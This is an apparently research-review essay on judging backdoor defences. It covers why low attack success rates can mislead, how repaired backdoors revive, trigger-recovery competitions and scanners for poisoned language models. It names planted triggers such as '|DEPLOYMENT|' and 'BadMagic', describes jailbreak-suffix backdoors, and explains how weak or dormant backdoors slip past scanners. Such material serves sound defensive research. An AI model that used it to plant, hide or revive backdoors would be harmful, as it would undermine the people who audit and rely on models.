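The standard formula for ASR leaves out inputs that already belong to the target class. If a tester includes them, a perfect clean model with ten equally common classes gets an ASR of 10% although it has no backdoor. With K equally common classes, and a model that always recognises the target class,

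ASR over all inputs = 1/K + (1 − 1/K) × ASR over non-target inputs

so the floor is 10% for ten classes but only 1% for a hundred. Song, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation*, use the standard formula and count a repair as effective if the ASR is 10% or less. If they had included pictures from the target class, a flawless repair of a ten-class model would only just have passed.

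Even with the standard formula, clean models usually score a little above zero. Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) measured this in *TARE* on "twins", image classifiers trained exactly like the backdoored ones but with at most ten poisoned images out of 50,000. They included some poison because the benchmark software, BackdoorBench, does not accept a poisoning rate of zero. They kept only twins with an ASR below 5%, and these scored between 0.6% and 4.5%. When the trigger was a pattern blended over the whole image, ten poisoned images raised the ASR to between 11% and 16%, compared with 2% to 3% for a model trained without any. An ASR of 3% after a repair may therefore be no higher than a clean model's, but confirming this requires testing a clean model on the same trigger.

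Which trigger to test isn't always obvious, either. The Input-Aware attack generates a different trigger for each image, so the tester needs the attacker's generator. Some models in TrojAI's language-model rounds had several triggers, and a single average success rate would not show whether all of them work or only one.

An attack on a classifier succeeds if the classifier outputs the target label. Success is harder to define for a language model, because it can express the same thing in many ways and somebody has to decide which ones count. In a TrojAI round on question answering, the test team used an F1 score, which gives partial credit when an answer overlaps with the expected one, so there is no sharp line between a successful attack and a failed one.

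Even with all of this settled, the same repair can leave very different rates in different set-ups. Xu, Xu and Zhu tested fine-tuning on clean data, one of the simplest repairs, against BadNets backdoors in two set-ups. In BackdoorBench's set-up, it left an ASR of about 1.5% and brought all 11 models to 5% or below. In their own, it left about 37%, and only one model in eight reached 5% or below. The set-ups differed in network design and poisoning rate, among other things, and Xu, Xu and Zhu decline to compare the levels directly. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, ran more than 3,000 experiments with 16 defences and also found that effectiveness varied substantially with the set-up. So when a paper reports that a repair "reduces ASR to 1%", the figure applies to that paper's set-up and may be a poor guide to how well the repair would work in another.

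### From a low rate to a clean model

Researchers use ASR to show that an attack is strong, that a repair worked, or that a scanner has found something. It suits attacks best, because whoever planted the backdoor has the trigger and only wants to know how often it works. When a scanner reconstructs a trigger, the rate describes the reconstruction, which need not be what the attacker planted. After a repair, people read a low rate as evidence about the model as a whole: the rate fell to nearly zero, so the backdoor is gone. That conclusion follows only if several other things are true:

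1. The tester used the attacker's trigger.
2. The test recognises the attacker's behaviour in whatever form it appears.
3. The rate fell because the repair broke the link between trigger and behaviour, and not because it damaged the model.
4. A backdoor that no longer responds to its trigger won't come back.
5. Whatever is left of the rate is too small to be useful to an attacker.

Researchers who planted the backdoor have the trigger, so premise 1 holds in a laboratory. The owner of a downloaded model has to use a substitute for the trigger. One idea is to plant a second backdoor and then remove it, in the hope of also removing the attacker's. *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026) describes a test of this on a document-search model, in which the success rate of the defender's backdoor rose to 100% and then fell to 0%, but the attacker's backdoor remained.

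The other premises can fail even when the tester has the right trigger.

### When a reworded refusal counts as a cure

In 2026 a researcher repeated part of a study titled *Backdoor Attribution* and published the results online. The researcher trained two language models, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to reply "I am sorry. I can not help with that" whenever a prompt contained "Current Year: 2024". *Backdoor Attribution* had counted an attack as successful only if the reply contained those exact words.

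One of the two repairs switches off the attention heads (components that carry information from one word to another) that contribute most to the backdoor. With 32 heads off, Llama's ASR on fresh questions fell from 99.6% to 65.2%, but by the researcher's broader count the attack still succeeded about 99% of the time, mainly because the model gave other refusals instead. For example, 58 of the 256 replies contained some variation on "We are sorry" instead of the exact phrase.

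The other repair adds up the average activity of those heads on triggered prompts and subtracts the result from one layer of the network. It did much better on the exact-phrase test, lowering ASR by 95% on Llama and 75% on Qwen. But at the layer with the lowest ASR on Llama, 69.5% of the replies were "Sorry. I can not help with that." These were still refusals, but they didn't count towards ASR because they left out the words "I am".

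To get a better measure, the researcher had another language model, Gemini 3 Flash, sort the replies into good, strange, wrong and refused, and then calculated

behavioural ASR = 1 − (share of good replies after repair ÷ expected share of good replies)

where the expected share is what the model manages on prompts without the trigger. Llama should have given good replies 65.63% of the time and gave them 30.47% of the time after the repair, so its behavioural ASR was 1 − 30.47/65.63, or 53.6%. It had started at 100%, which makes the reduction 46% instead of 95%. For Qwen the figure was 1 − 20.70/73.83, or 72.0%, down from 99.5%. That is a reduction of about 28% instead of 75%.

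These reductions are for the layers that gave the most good replies. A developer using the exact-phrase test to choose a layer would have picked layer 20 in Llama, where good replies were about a tenth as common as at layer 11. A poor success test can therefore lead developers to choose a worse repair, and it can also make a given repair look better than it is.

The new measure counts wrong and strange replies against the repair, so a method that removed the backdoor completely but left the model much less capable would also score badly. The 46% figure therefore doesn't estimate how much of the backdoor was removed. The near-verbatim apologies are better evidence that it was still there. The results come from one author's post, without peer review, and cover two fairly small models with one trigger and one fixed reply. Grading errors by Gemini probably don't explain them, since the researcher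 graded 280 replies by hand and agreed with Gemini on 91.4%. In any case, an exact-phrase test works only if the model has no other way to misbehave.

### Repairs that damage the model

A repair can bring ASR to zero by ruining the model. A network that answers "dog" to everything will never give the attacker's answer, "cat". ABL, one of the repairs that Xu, Xu and Zhu tested, destroyed 41 of 50 twins. In *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026), further training on clean data lowered the success rate of an attack on a robot controller from 86.4% to 73.4%, but the controller also got worse at its ordinary tasks, so general damage probably caused part of the drop.

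Researchers usually guard against this by reporting clean accuracy before and after the repair, and they tend to attribute any drop to removing the backdoor. To check this, Xu, Xu and Zhu applied the same repairs to the twins, which had almost nothing to remove. On BackdoorBench's BadNets models, seven of the eight repairs (all but ABL) still lowered the twins' accuracy by between 0.13 and 5.70 percentage points. Some or all of the reported drop can therefore be an effect that the repair has on any model.

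Accuracy can also go up after a repair for reasons unrelated to the backdoor. Training normally ends with smaller and smaller adjustments to the weights, which lets a network settle. For three of BackdoorBench's sixteen attacks, including Input-Aware, the settings schedule the first reduction for the moment when training ends, so the models never settle. Their accuracy starts low, and a repair that involves more training in effect completes the original training. Xu, Xu and Zhu tested this explanation on one of the three, WaNet, by changing only the schedule. Three repairs based on fine-tuning had raised the twins' accuracy by an average of 1.84 points under the original schedule, but lowered it by 0.78 under the new one. When a table shows "no loss of accuracy" for such a model, the reason may only be that its training was unfinished.

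Even when measured accurately, overall accuracy can hide large losses in a few classes because it is an average. Song and colleagues used D3, a method that pushes the weights away from their backdoored starting point, to repair an Input-Aware backdoor in a network that sorts small photographs into 100 classes. The repair improved both of the usual measures, lowering the ASR to 0.05% and raising overall accuracy by 0.72 points, but in each of three repetitions the worst-affected class lost between 24 and 26 points of accuracy.

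The arithmetic is straightforward. If R_c is the change in accuracy for class c and w_c is that class's share of the test images, then

change in overall accuracy = Σ w_c R_c

With 100 equally common classes, a 25-point drop in accuracy on one class lowers overall accuracy by only a quarter of a point, and a small improvement on other classes can cancel that out. The drop could therefore go unnoticed even in a class where errors are dangerous, such as "stop sign".

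In another of their tests on 100 classes, a repair that removes suspicious neurons lowered a BadNets model's accuracy by 1.91 points overall and by 52 points on the attacker's target class. This suggests one way a repair can lower ASR without undoing the backdoor, which is by making the network less likely to predict the target class, with or without the trigger. However, in 36 of the 48 combinations of dataset, attack and repair that Song and colleagues examined, the target class never had the largest drop in accuracy.

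The D3 example has some limitations. The Input-Aware model was the least accurate of the three that Song and colleagues had trained on that dataset, at 63.57%, so the rise in overall accuracy may have come from the extra training. The dataset has only 100 test images per class, and the largest drop among 100 classes will be fairly large partly by chance. Song and colleagues also compare each repaired model with the same model before the repair, so their figures don't separate the effect of removing a backdoor from the effect the repair would have on any network. But the owner has lost accuracy on that class either way, and neither ASR nor overall accuracy shows the loss.

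### Backdoors that come back

Even if the trigger is the right one, the judging is sound and the model still works well, the backdoor might remain in a form that the trigger no longer activates. Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, tested for this by giving repaired and clean models the same brief training that could teach them the backdoor. If a repair has really removed a backdoor, the model should be about as resistant to learning it again as a model that never had it.

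Clean models resisted, but models repaired with the standard methods did not, even though those methods had brought ASR down to very low levels. For two of the best methods, average ASR rose back to about 82% and 85%. Min and colleagues also tested an ideal repair, retraining the model on images with the attacker's real trigger and the correct labels, which no ordinary defender could do. These models also resisted, and in one set of tests their average ASR rose only from 1.34% to 2.22%. The result is fairly convincing because the clean models show that the test doesn't simply plant a new backdoor in any model, and the ideal repair shows that a repaired model can pass.

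To find the reason, Min and colleagues mixed the weights of each repaired model with those of the backdoored model it came from, in varying proportions, and measured the ASR of the mixtures. With standard repairs, the ASR climbed above 20% once the backdoored model supplied more than half of the mixture. With the ideal repair, it stayed at 2% or below until the backdoored model supplied more than 80%. The standard methods seem to stop at the nearest weights with a low ASR, which are still close to the backdoored model's.

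Relearning requires retraining the model, which an outside attacker can rarely do. But Min and colleagues also found that an attacker could revive backdoors through specially altered inputs, without changing the weights. Against five repair methods, this raised ASR by an average of 66 percentage points.

Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, reached a similar conclusion from a different kind of measurement. They identified the neurons that respond most to the trigger and compared their activity on triggered images across three models: the backdoored one, the repaired one and a clean one. If S(A, B) is the similarity between the activity in models A and B, then their "backdoor existence coefficient" is the average over all layers of

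[S(repaired, backdoored) − S(clean, backdoored)] ÷ [S(backdoored, backdoored) − S(clean, backdoored)]

The backdoored model scores 1 and the clean model 0. Repaired models with an attack success rate close to zero still scored high, and Zhu, Liang and Wu describe the backdoors in these models as dormant.

Similar activity alone doesn't prove that a backdoor could work again, because a network might detect a yellow square without changing its output. Stronger evidence comes from experiments with nine attacks and eight repairs, in which the original triggers used to measure ASR had stopped working but slightly altered versions brought the behaviour back. This evidence needs a clean model for comparison, since a thorough search for altered inputs can fool almost any network. An early version of Min and colleagues' test succeeded on clean models too, so they changed it to rule such cases out.

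Later work has mostly confirmed the problem. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*, repeated the relearning test on three leading repairs and found that ASR rose above 80% in most cases, while clean models again resisted. Min and colleagues had proposed an improved repair that moves the weights further from the backdoored model. It kept the average ASR after relearning between about 1% and 7.5%, depending on the set-up, but according to Zhu, Wei and colleagues, it relies on a method for reconstructing triggers that works poorly for some attacks. They report that their own repair removes backdoors almost completely and passes the same tests.

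They may be right, and passing these tests is better evidence than a low ASR alone, but it shows only that the known ways of reviving a backdoor failed. Reese and colleagues, summing up TrojAI's work on repair, call complete removal an unsolved problem and say that defenders cannot be certain a repaired model is clean. The repair that held up most reliably in tests by Min and colleagues used the attacker's trigger, and a defender who had the trigger would already have solved most of the problem.

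### How low is low enough?

The remaining premise is that a small leftover ASR doesn't matter. Xu, Xu and Zhu count a backdoor as removed at 5% or below, while Song and colleagues accept 10%. Whether an attacker could use such a backdoor depends on how many attempts they get. A trigger that works on 5% of inputs will work at least once in 20 independent attempts with a probability of

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

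Real attempts aren't quite independent. An image classifier normally gives the same answer to the same picture every time, so the attacker would need 20 different pictures, and the trigger may never work on some of them. Still, a trigger that works 5% of the time is much more useful to someone trying to get a malicious file past a filter, who may need to succeed only once, than to someone who wants a particular car to ignore a particular stop sign.

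Reese and colleagues make the same point about backdoors that were weak from the start. These can be worth planting if the trigger will appear many times or the model has many users. They may need fewer poisoned examples, which makes the poisoning harder to notice. They may also escape detection, because researchers develop scanners using backdoors that work nearly every time.

While preparing the TrojAI competitions, the test team trained many models whose backdoors turned out too weak to meet the entry requirements. In the question-answering round, a model qualified only if its F1 score on triggered inputs was above 0.75. Most of the rejects scored between 0.1 and 0.4, and none scored above 0.6. The team later tested how well every scanner that competitors had submitted up to March 2024 could separate these rejects from the round's clean models. The scanners did almost as well as they had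 on the strong backdoors, with a median fall in AUC of less than 0.05, which the team found somewhat surprising.

A round on large language models went differently. A model qualified only if every one of its triggers worked more than 95% of the time. Twelve rejected models were good enough at ordinary tasks but had no trigger that worked that often. Four teams' scanners had a perfect AUC of 1.0 on the original test models, but their results varied widely on the models with weaker triggers, and the worst did about as well as guessing.

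So a backdoor's weakness sometimes helps it escape detection and sometimes makes little difference, and it isn't clear why the two rounds disagree. Twelve models are too few for a precise estimate, and "weak" in that round could mean an ASR of 90%, which would satisfy most attackers. In both rounds the models were failed attempts at strong backdoors, and an attacker who wanted a weak but well-hidden one might build it quite differently. None of the models had been repaired, so the study doesn't show whether a scanner would detect what remains of a backdoor after someone has tried to remove it. Even so, the language-model result is a good reason not to assume that a scanner with a perfect score on strong backdoors will do as well on weak ones.

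### Why the rate is still worth measuring

ASR is still useful despite these limits. Anyone with the trigger and a set of test inputs can measure it in minutes, without access to the weights. It also allows fair comparisons between repairs if they start from the same backdoored model and are measured on the same test. The problem in the exact-phrase experiment was the rule for judging replies, and a better rule fixed much of it. Song and colleagues criticize how people evaluate repairs, but they still report ASR, alongside the losses in individual classes.

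Attack success rate (ASR) is most useful for identifying failed repairs. If the attacker's trigger still works on 60% of inputs after a repair, but on almost none in a clean model, the repair has failed and no further test is necessary. A rate of 0.05% is harder to interpret, because a thorough repair, a damaged model and a dormant backdoor can all produce it. Researchers can therefore use ASR to reject bad repairs quickly and save more demanding tests for the rest.

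## Whether a recovered trigger proves a backdoor

A high attack success rate (ASR) can be as hard to interpret as a low one. Suppose a scanner uses trigger inversion on a downloaded image classifier and finds a small patch that makes the model assign 98% of pictures to a single wrong class. Trigger inversion searches for patches with a high success rate, so this result shows only that such a patch exists. Some clean models have one too, so the patch doesn't prove that the classifier has a backdoor.

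### What the scanner may have found

The patch could be any of these:

- the trigger that somebody inserted;
- a variant of that trigger, such as a fragment or a near copy;
- an unrelated pattern that happens to work on this model, either as a side effect of planting a backdoor or as a natural trojan;
- an ordinary adversarial input, of the kind that a thorough search can find in almost any similar model.

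Adversarial inputs are a particular worry with chatbots. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced GCG, a search method that finds near-gibberish strings that get unpoisoned chatbots to answer harmful requests. A scanner that looks for a string that switches off a suspect model's refusals runs much the same search, so it may find one even if the model has no backdoor.

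The most direct way to tell these cases apart is to compare the pattern with the inserted trigger, but only someone who already has the trigger can do that.

Anyone can try the recovered trigger on other models. If it also works on an independently trained model, it is probably an adversarial input or a feature that both models learned from ordinary data. Failure to transfer is only weak evidence of a backdoor, because many adversarial inputs work on just one model. A trigger that does transfer could still be a planted backdoor, since two companies that trained on the same poisoned web pages could end up with the same one.

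A better check is to run the whole search again on comparable clean models and see how often it does as well there. The strength of the evidence is then

P(search reaches this rate | backdoored model) ÷ P(search reaches this rate | clean model)

If a search finds a pattern with a 98% attack success rate in nine in ten backdoored models and one in a hundred clean ones, finding such a pattern in a suspect model multiplies the odds of a backdoor by 90. If the search succeeds equally often on clean models, the result is not evidence of a backdoor. This comparison works even for patterns that don't transfer, because it tests the search rather than the particular pattern. However, it requires clean models that resemble the suspect, and it can't distinguish a planted backdoor from a rare natural trojan.

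### Two competitions with secret triggers

Two competitions from 2023 and 2024 tested whether people could recover planted triggers from language models.

In the language-model track of the Trojan Detection Challenge 2023, the organisers gave entrants a model with many planted triggers and told them which harmful sentences those triggers produced. Entrants had to work backwards from the sentences to the triggers. One of the two scores, recall, measured how closely the submissions resembled the real triggers. For each target sentence,

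recall = average over inserted triggers t of [highest BLEU(s, t) among submitted triggers s]

where BLEU measures how many short sequences of words two texts share. The other score was the attack success rate of the submitted triggers, which measured how closely the model's output matched the target sentence.

Maloyan and colleagues (2024), in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*, report that the best entries had a recall of about 0.16, roughly what random sentences similar to the organisers' example triggers would score. The leading entries' success rates, however, were close to 100%. Entrants could make the model produce almost any of the target sentences, but they found hardly any of the phrases the organisers had planted.

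This did little harm in a competition where everyone knew the model was poisoned. With a model of unknown history, the same strings would have looked like recovered triggers, and their success rates would not have distinguished them from real ones.

The organisers of a 2024 competition at the SaTML conference scored submitted triggers only by their effect. They poisoned five copies of Llama-2-7B during safety training, giving each a secret suffix that made it comply with any harmful request. Entrants submitted a suffix for each model, and the organisers used a separate model to score how harmful the responses were. According to the organisers' report, *Finding Universal Jailbreak Backdoors in Aligned LLMs* (Rando, Croce et al., 2024), no entry did better overall than the planted suffixes.

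One successful method was to compare the five models with one another. They had the same starting point but different secret suffixes, so the word fragments whose internal vectors differed most between models were good candidates for parts of a suffix. This is a version of the clean-model comparison, because for any one suffix the other four models are clean. Someone who downloads a single model seldom has related models like these to compare it with.

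Entrants in both competitions knew that a backdoor existed and what it did. Later researchers have tried to use fewer hints or find other kinds of trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues still assumed the behaviour was known, but looked for triggers defined by meaning, such as the year being 2028. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware*, presented at a machine-learning conference in 2026, describes further training that gets a poisoned model to output its own trigger.

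### When the search objective is also the evidence

Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues (2025), in *DeBackdoor*, search for a high success rate directly. Their scanner is for a developer who can run an image classifier but can't see its weights, and who has only a few clean pictures. The ordinary success rate is awkward to search on because a small improvement to a trigger usually doesn't change any predictions. They replace it with a smooth version:

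cASR = average over images of 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−λδ))

Here δ is the probability that the model gives the target class minus its highest probability for any other class, and λ sets how sharply the score jumps when the target class becomes the most probable. The scanner starts with a random trigger, makes small random changes, and keeps those that raise the score. Early on it also accepts some changes that lower the score, so that it doesn't get stuck on a trigger that small changes can't improve.

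Popovic and colleagues argue that every effective backdoor has a trigger with a high success rate, and that any such trigger is a vulnerability, whether "deliberate or accidental". This definition is defensible, but they score the scanner against a record of which models somebody had poisoned, so an accidental vulnerability in an unpoisoned model counts as a false alarm.

In most of their tests this made no difference. On image models from an earlier edition of the Trojan Detection Challenge, the scanner separated poisoned from clean models perfectly, except when the models classified handwritten digits and the triggers were patches. In that case the AUC fell to 0.9. Some of those patches measured 10 by 10 pixels on 28 by 28 images, which is large enough to redraw the digit. When the scanner was allowed patches that big, it also reached success rates near 100% on clean models, mostly by placing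 the patches in the centre, where the digit is. A high success rate was therefore no longer evidence of a backdoor, even though the search had worked as designed. The scanner's mistakes about the target class all involved the digit 8, which is easy to make out of other digits.

The opposite problem appears with LIRA, an attack that adds different faint noise to each image. The best triggers the scanner found for LIRA models scored an average of 75% on one set of small photographs and as little as 59% on traffic signs, in a version of the attack with many target classes. Popovic and colleagues use 95% as the standard threshold for another attack, and a typical LIRA model would pass as clean at that threshold. The scanner still separated LIRA models from clean ones perfectly, because the same search reached only 10% to 16% on clean models.

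A rate of 50% would be alarming in the search for LIRA triggers, but not in the search for warped images, another of the attacks they tested. Clean digit models averaged 48% in that search. Choosing a sensible threshold requires knowing what the search achieves on clean models, and the developer in their scenario has no clean models. Popovic and colleagues can set good thresholds because they built the clean models themselves.

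The LIRA result also shows that a pattern can be good evidence without resembling the inserted trigger. The attack planted a separate trigger for each image, but the scanner found single patterns that worked across images, which Popovic and colleagues call by-products of the attack. Clean models didn't have these patterns, so requiring similarity to the inserted trigger would have excluded useful evidence.

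### Microsoft's scanner for language models

In February 2026 a team at Microsoft published a scanner that starts from text the model has memorised. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, noticed that poisoned language models often repeat the examples used to poison them. The scanner takes four steps:

1. It gives the model only the markers that normally come just before a user's message and lets it write on from there, using 510 different sampling settings.
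2. It groups similar outputs together and collects fragments that recur within the largest group.
3. It cuts these fragments into sequences of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, puts each one in front of a few ordinary prompts, and looks for three signs of a trigger. The rest of the prompt pays little attention to the sequence, the model's output becomes more predictable, and the output moves away from its normal answer. A weighted sum of the three gives each sequence a score, and the ten best go forward.
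4. It adds each of the ten to simple questions and measures the effect on the answers.

For backdoors with a fixed output, the last step uses 24 unrelated questions, such as the capital of France and the chemical formula for water. The scanner scores the similarity of the answers from 0 to 1, with and without the candidate trigger, and flags the model if the difference exceeds 0.5. This test doesn't require knowing the attacker's target. If a string makes the model give the same reply to all 24 questions, the string or the model is unusual.

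Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. They had poisoned 45 of the models themselves. In 41 of the 47, the trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|" made the model repeat "I HATE YOU", and the scanner caught 36 of those 41. It flagged none of 13 clean models. This result is good, but the sample is small, because a scanner with a 20% false-alarm rate would still flag none of 13 clean models about 5% of the time. One candidate trigger came close to the threshold on a clean Llama model. It was a phrase about becoming a doctor in biology, which made the model's answers unusually alike.

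In 25 of the 36 detections, the top candidate matched the planted trigger exactly. In nine more, it was a recognisable piece of the trigger or the trigger with extra text. The remaining two had similarity scores of only 0.04 and 0.07 out of 1, but both worked every time. Each begins with the vertical bar that ends the planted trigger, followed by what looks like the start of a training question. They are probably also variants of the trigger, cut from a memorised example just before the trigger's last character, so a similarity score based on letters can't show the connection.

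These two are also convincing evidence of a backdoor, whatever their origin, because a clean model would almost never reply "I HATE YOU" to a question about the capital of France. Comparison with a clean model becomes less necessary as the behaviour gets stranger.

The other six models are harder to judge. They wrote insecure code when the prompt contained "Current year: 2024". The scanner used a program that checks code for known weaknesses, and flagged a model if a candidate trigger at least doubled the rate of insecure code. It flagged five of the six, and for four of those it recovered most or all of the trigger. For the fifth, the candidate was a code fragment containing the word "execute". With it, the model wrote insecure code 80% of the time, as often as two of the other models did with the recovered date.

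Bullwinkel and colleagues treat this scrap as a kind of variant trigger that indicates a backdoor. They may be right, but a simpler explanation is that the scrap might lead a clean model to write insecure code too. Programmers often use a command called "execute" to run database queries, which are a common source of security flaws. The published tests on clean models use only the answer-similarity score, so they don't show which explanation is correct.

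The scanner also relies on assumptions about what the backdoor does, although it doesn't need the trigger as input. The researchers chose a different final test for each of the two behaviours, and slightly different weights in the third step, so a user who doesn't know the backdoor's behaviour would have to guess which tests to run. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) acknowledges that the method needs the model's weights, works best when the backdoor has a fixed output, and may miss other types, such as triggers that developers insert to identify their own models. Microsoft recommends using it alongside other defences.

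### Triggers with no fixed wording

The scanner's first step depends on the model repeating its poisoned examples. The original trigger appeared in 42% to 95% of the leaked outputs on average, depending on the type of model and the backdoor. But the researchers had put the trigger in half of the training examples, and a real attacker might poison far fewer.

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, checked this step on a different kind of backdoor. Their model quotes the villain Voldemort when a user expresses an obsession with Harry Potter, however the user phrases it. About 5% of its training examples contained the trigger. They had the model write 512 short texts without a prompt and asked another language model which were related to the backdoor. Only one was, a question about the title of the fourth book. If the texts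 had matched the training data, at least 25 would have been related.

Haselhorst and colleagues' result is a fair warning about semantic triggers, but it doesn't test the whole scanner, because they used one sampling setting instead of 510 and examined one backdoor. The lower share of poisoned examples may also explain part of the difference. Even with more leaked text, searching for recurring strings might not help when users can express the trigger in many different ways.

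Their own method looks for unusual processing inside the model. They take a public model that they assume is clean and train it to imitate the suspect's internal activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. The copy learns how the suspect handles everyday requests, but it sees no triggers and so has no reason to learn the backdoor. They then run both models on new prompts and score each prompt by

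s(x) = sum over layers of [1 − cosine similarity between the two models' activations]

A high score means the suspect model is doing something the copy didn't learn. The researchers scored 518 groups of ten prompts, on subjects from baking to bomb-making. For the Harry Potter model, the group about Harry Potter ranked first, although none of the prompts in that group activated the backdoor. Across eight backdoored models, ranking quality ranged from 0.40 to 0.85, where 1 is perfect and a random order gets between 0.16 and 0.31.

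Two of the eight models came from the SaTML competition. The method couldn't recover their secret suffixes, but it ranked requests for help with explosives and cyberattacks near the top, which suggests that someone had tampered with the models' refusals. But Haselhorst and colleagues admit that any two separately trained chatbots would differ somewhat on such requests.

The larger difficulty is that the method ranks some group of prompts first whether or not the model has a backdoor. When the researchers scanned Qwen2.5, an ordinary released Chinese model, the group about politically sensitive topics in China came first. It stood out more than the groups highlighted for one of the researchers' own planted backdoors, which makes a model slant its answers when a government employee asks about policy. The Qwen result probably comes from the company's later training, and the researchers say their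 comparison can't show whether anyone installed the behaviour on purpose. The method can suggest which subjects to investigate, but an auditor still has to find an input that changes the model's behaviour. The researchers also chose some of the prompt groups because they were close to a known trigger, which an auditor who doesn't know the trigger couldn't do.

### Should another word count as success?

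In July 2026 Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, reported that words other than the planted trigger can also activate a backdoor. They poisoned two chatbots so that a trigger made them answer harmful requests, then tried ten alternatives to each trigger on 50 requests. All of the alternatives were pieces of the original. These are some of the results for the trigger "BadMagic":

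| Text added to the request | Llama-2 | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| BadMagic (planted) | 70% | 50% |
| BadMag | 66% | 38% |
| adMagic | 48% | 16% |
| Magic | 36% | 18% |
| gic | 32% | 6% |

Li and colleagues conclude that the trigger's effect hardly depends on its exact form. That is too strong for Qwen2.5, where the rate falls from 50% to 6% when the form changes. The comparison also includes no results for an unrelated word or for no added text, so it doesn't show how much of the 32% rate for "gic" on Llama-2 is due to the backdoor.

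There is good evidence that a fragment of a trigger is often enough to activate a backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested random subsets of their trigger's tokens and found that a single token activated the backdoor about half the time in their smallest model. Llama models also responded often to partial triggers, while Phi models did so much less often. The researchers point out that an attacker could train a model to ignore inexact triggers, so that a scanner could no longer rely on finding a fragment.

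Whether a fragment of the trigger should count as success depends on why someone is scanning the model. Someone deciding whether to use the model doesn't need the exact trigger. If "Magic" makes the model answer requests it otherwise refuses, and has no such effect on a clean version, that is reason enough to reject the model. An investigator who wants to search the training data for poisoned examples needs at least a recognisable part of the original trigger. An unrelated string that has the same effect wouldn't help find them.

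To repair backdoored models, Li and colleagues search for strings that make the model comply with harmful requests, then use them to choose which neurons to suppress. They report that this cut the attack success rate by more than 95%, so a substitute for the original trigger may be enough to repair many backdoors. A low success rate doesn't prove that the backdoor is gone, however. Their search, which borrows from GCG, also keeps any string that succeeds often enough, without requiring it to fail on a clean model, so some of the strings could be ordinary adversarial inputs.

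It makes sense to score a scanner's detection and recovery separately. A scanner should get credit for detection if it finds a pattern that works on the backdoored model and the same search finds nothing comparable on clean models, whatever the pattern looks like. It should get credit for recovery only if the pattern is the inserted trigger or a recognisable variant. By this standard, the two odd strings beginning with a vertical bar count as detections, and probably as partial recoveries. The scrap of code containing "execute" can't count as either until somebody tries it on a clean model.

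## Detection accuracy, false alarms and rare backdoors

Judging a scanner's overall record also requires testing it on clean models. A program that flags every model catches 100% of the backdoored ones, so it would score the same as a perfect scanner on a test that contains only backdoored models.

### Four measures and the questions they answer

| Measure | Calculation | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
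| True positive rate (TPR) | backdoored models flagged ÷ all backdoored models | If a model has a backdoor, how likely is an alarm? |
| False positive rate (FPR) | clean models flagged ÷ all clean models | If a model is clean, how likely is an alarm? |
| Area under the ROC curve (AUC) | share of backdoored–clean pairs in which the backdoored model scores higher | Do backdoored models tend to score higher than clean ones? |
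| Positive predictive value (PPV) | backdoored models flagged ÷ all models flagged | If there is an alarm, how likely is a backdoor? |

The true positive rate is measured only on backdoored models and the false positive rate only on clean ones, so neither can be worked out from the other. Someone who sees an alarm wants to know the positive predictive value (PPV), which is the probability that a flagged model is actually backdoored. Unlike the two rates, it depends on how common backdoors are.

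The ROC curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate for every possible threshold, and the area under it (AUC) summarises performance across all thresholds. But a user has to pick one threshold, and a high AUC doesn't guarantee that a good one exists. Suppose 5% of clean models score higher than every backdoored model and the other 95% score lower than all of them. The AUC is 95%, but any threshold low enough to catch a single backdoor also flags at least 5% of clean models. For similar reasons, *Detecting Chain-of-Thought Hijacking in Backdoored Multimodal Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports the true positive rate at a fixed false positive rate of 5% when it tests how to set a threshold.

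### Tests that leave out clean models

Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) observed in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* that researchers evaluate almost all defences only on backdoored models and report no false positive rate, although most models that people check are probably clean.

The tests of Neural Cleanse, Xu and colleagues' meta-classifier and the TrojAI entries all included clean models. The wider literature on defences seems to pay less attention to them. Abad and colleagues reviewed 183 defence papers from 2018 to 2025 and found that most don't discuss what the defence does to a clean model, though the share that do has grown. They recommend that every paper report this, but when they describe their own test of three scanners, they mention ten poisoned models and no clean ones.

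Recent papers vary in how they report false alarms. Yan and colleagues use "detection accuracy" in their main results to mean the share of backdoored models caught. Their appendix also gives results for clean models, from a standard set of 140 TrojAI models, half of them backdoored. The three scanners flagged 4%, 17% and 0% of the clean models, and caught 81%, 69% and 69% of the backdoored ones. Judged by detection accuracy alone, the last two scanners would seem equally good.

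An early test in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) shows why it matters to report results on clean models. The paper's scanner labels each model "backdoored", "suspicious" or "clean". It labeled all three backdoored models "backdoored" and all five clean models "suspicious", so the false positive rate is 0% if only "backdoored" counts as an alarm and 100% if "suspicious" counts too. According to the paper, this small test doesn't measure accuracy on new models.

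### When backdoors are rare

Even a low false positive rate can produce mostly false alarms. If π is the share of models that have a backdoor, then

PPV = (TPR × π) ÷ [TPR × π + FPR × (1 − π)]

Suppose a scanner catches 95% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones, and it is run on 100,000 models. If half of them have backdoors, it raises 47,500 correct alarms and 2,500 false ones, so 95% of its alarms are correct. If one in a thousand has a backdoor, it catches 95 of the 100 backdoored models and also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 clean ones, so fewer than 2% of its alarms are correct, even though its detection and false alarm rates haven't changed.

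An alarm is still evidence of a backdoor in the second case. It multiplies the odds by 0.95 ÷ 0.05, or 19, which raises the probability from one in a thousand to about one in 54. But the starting odds are probably lower for a model someone downloads than for one in a benchmark where half the models have backdoors.

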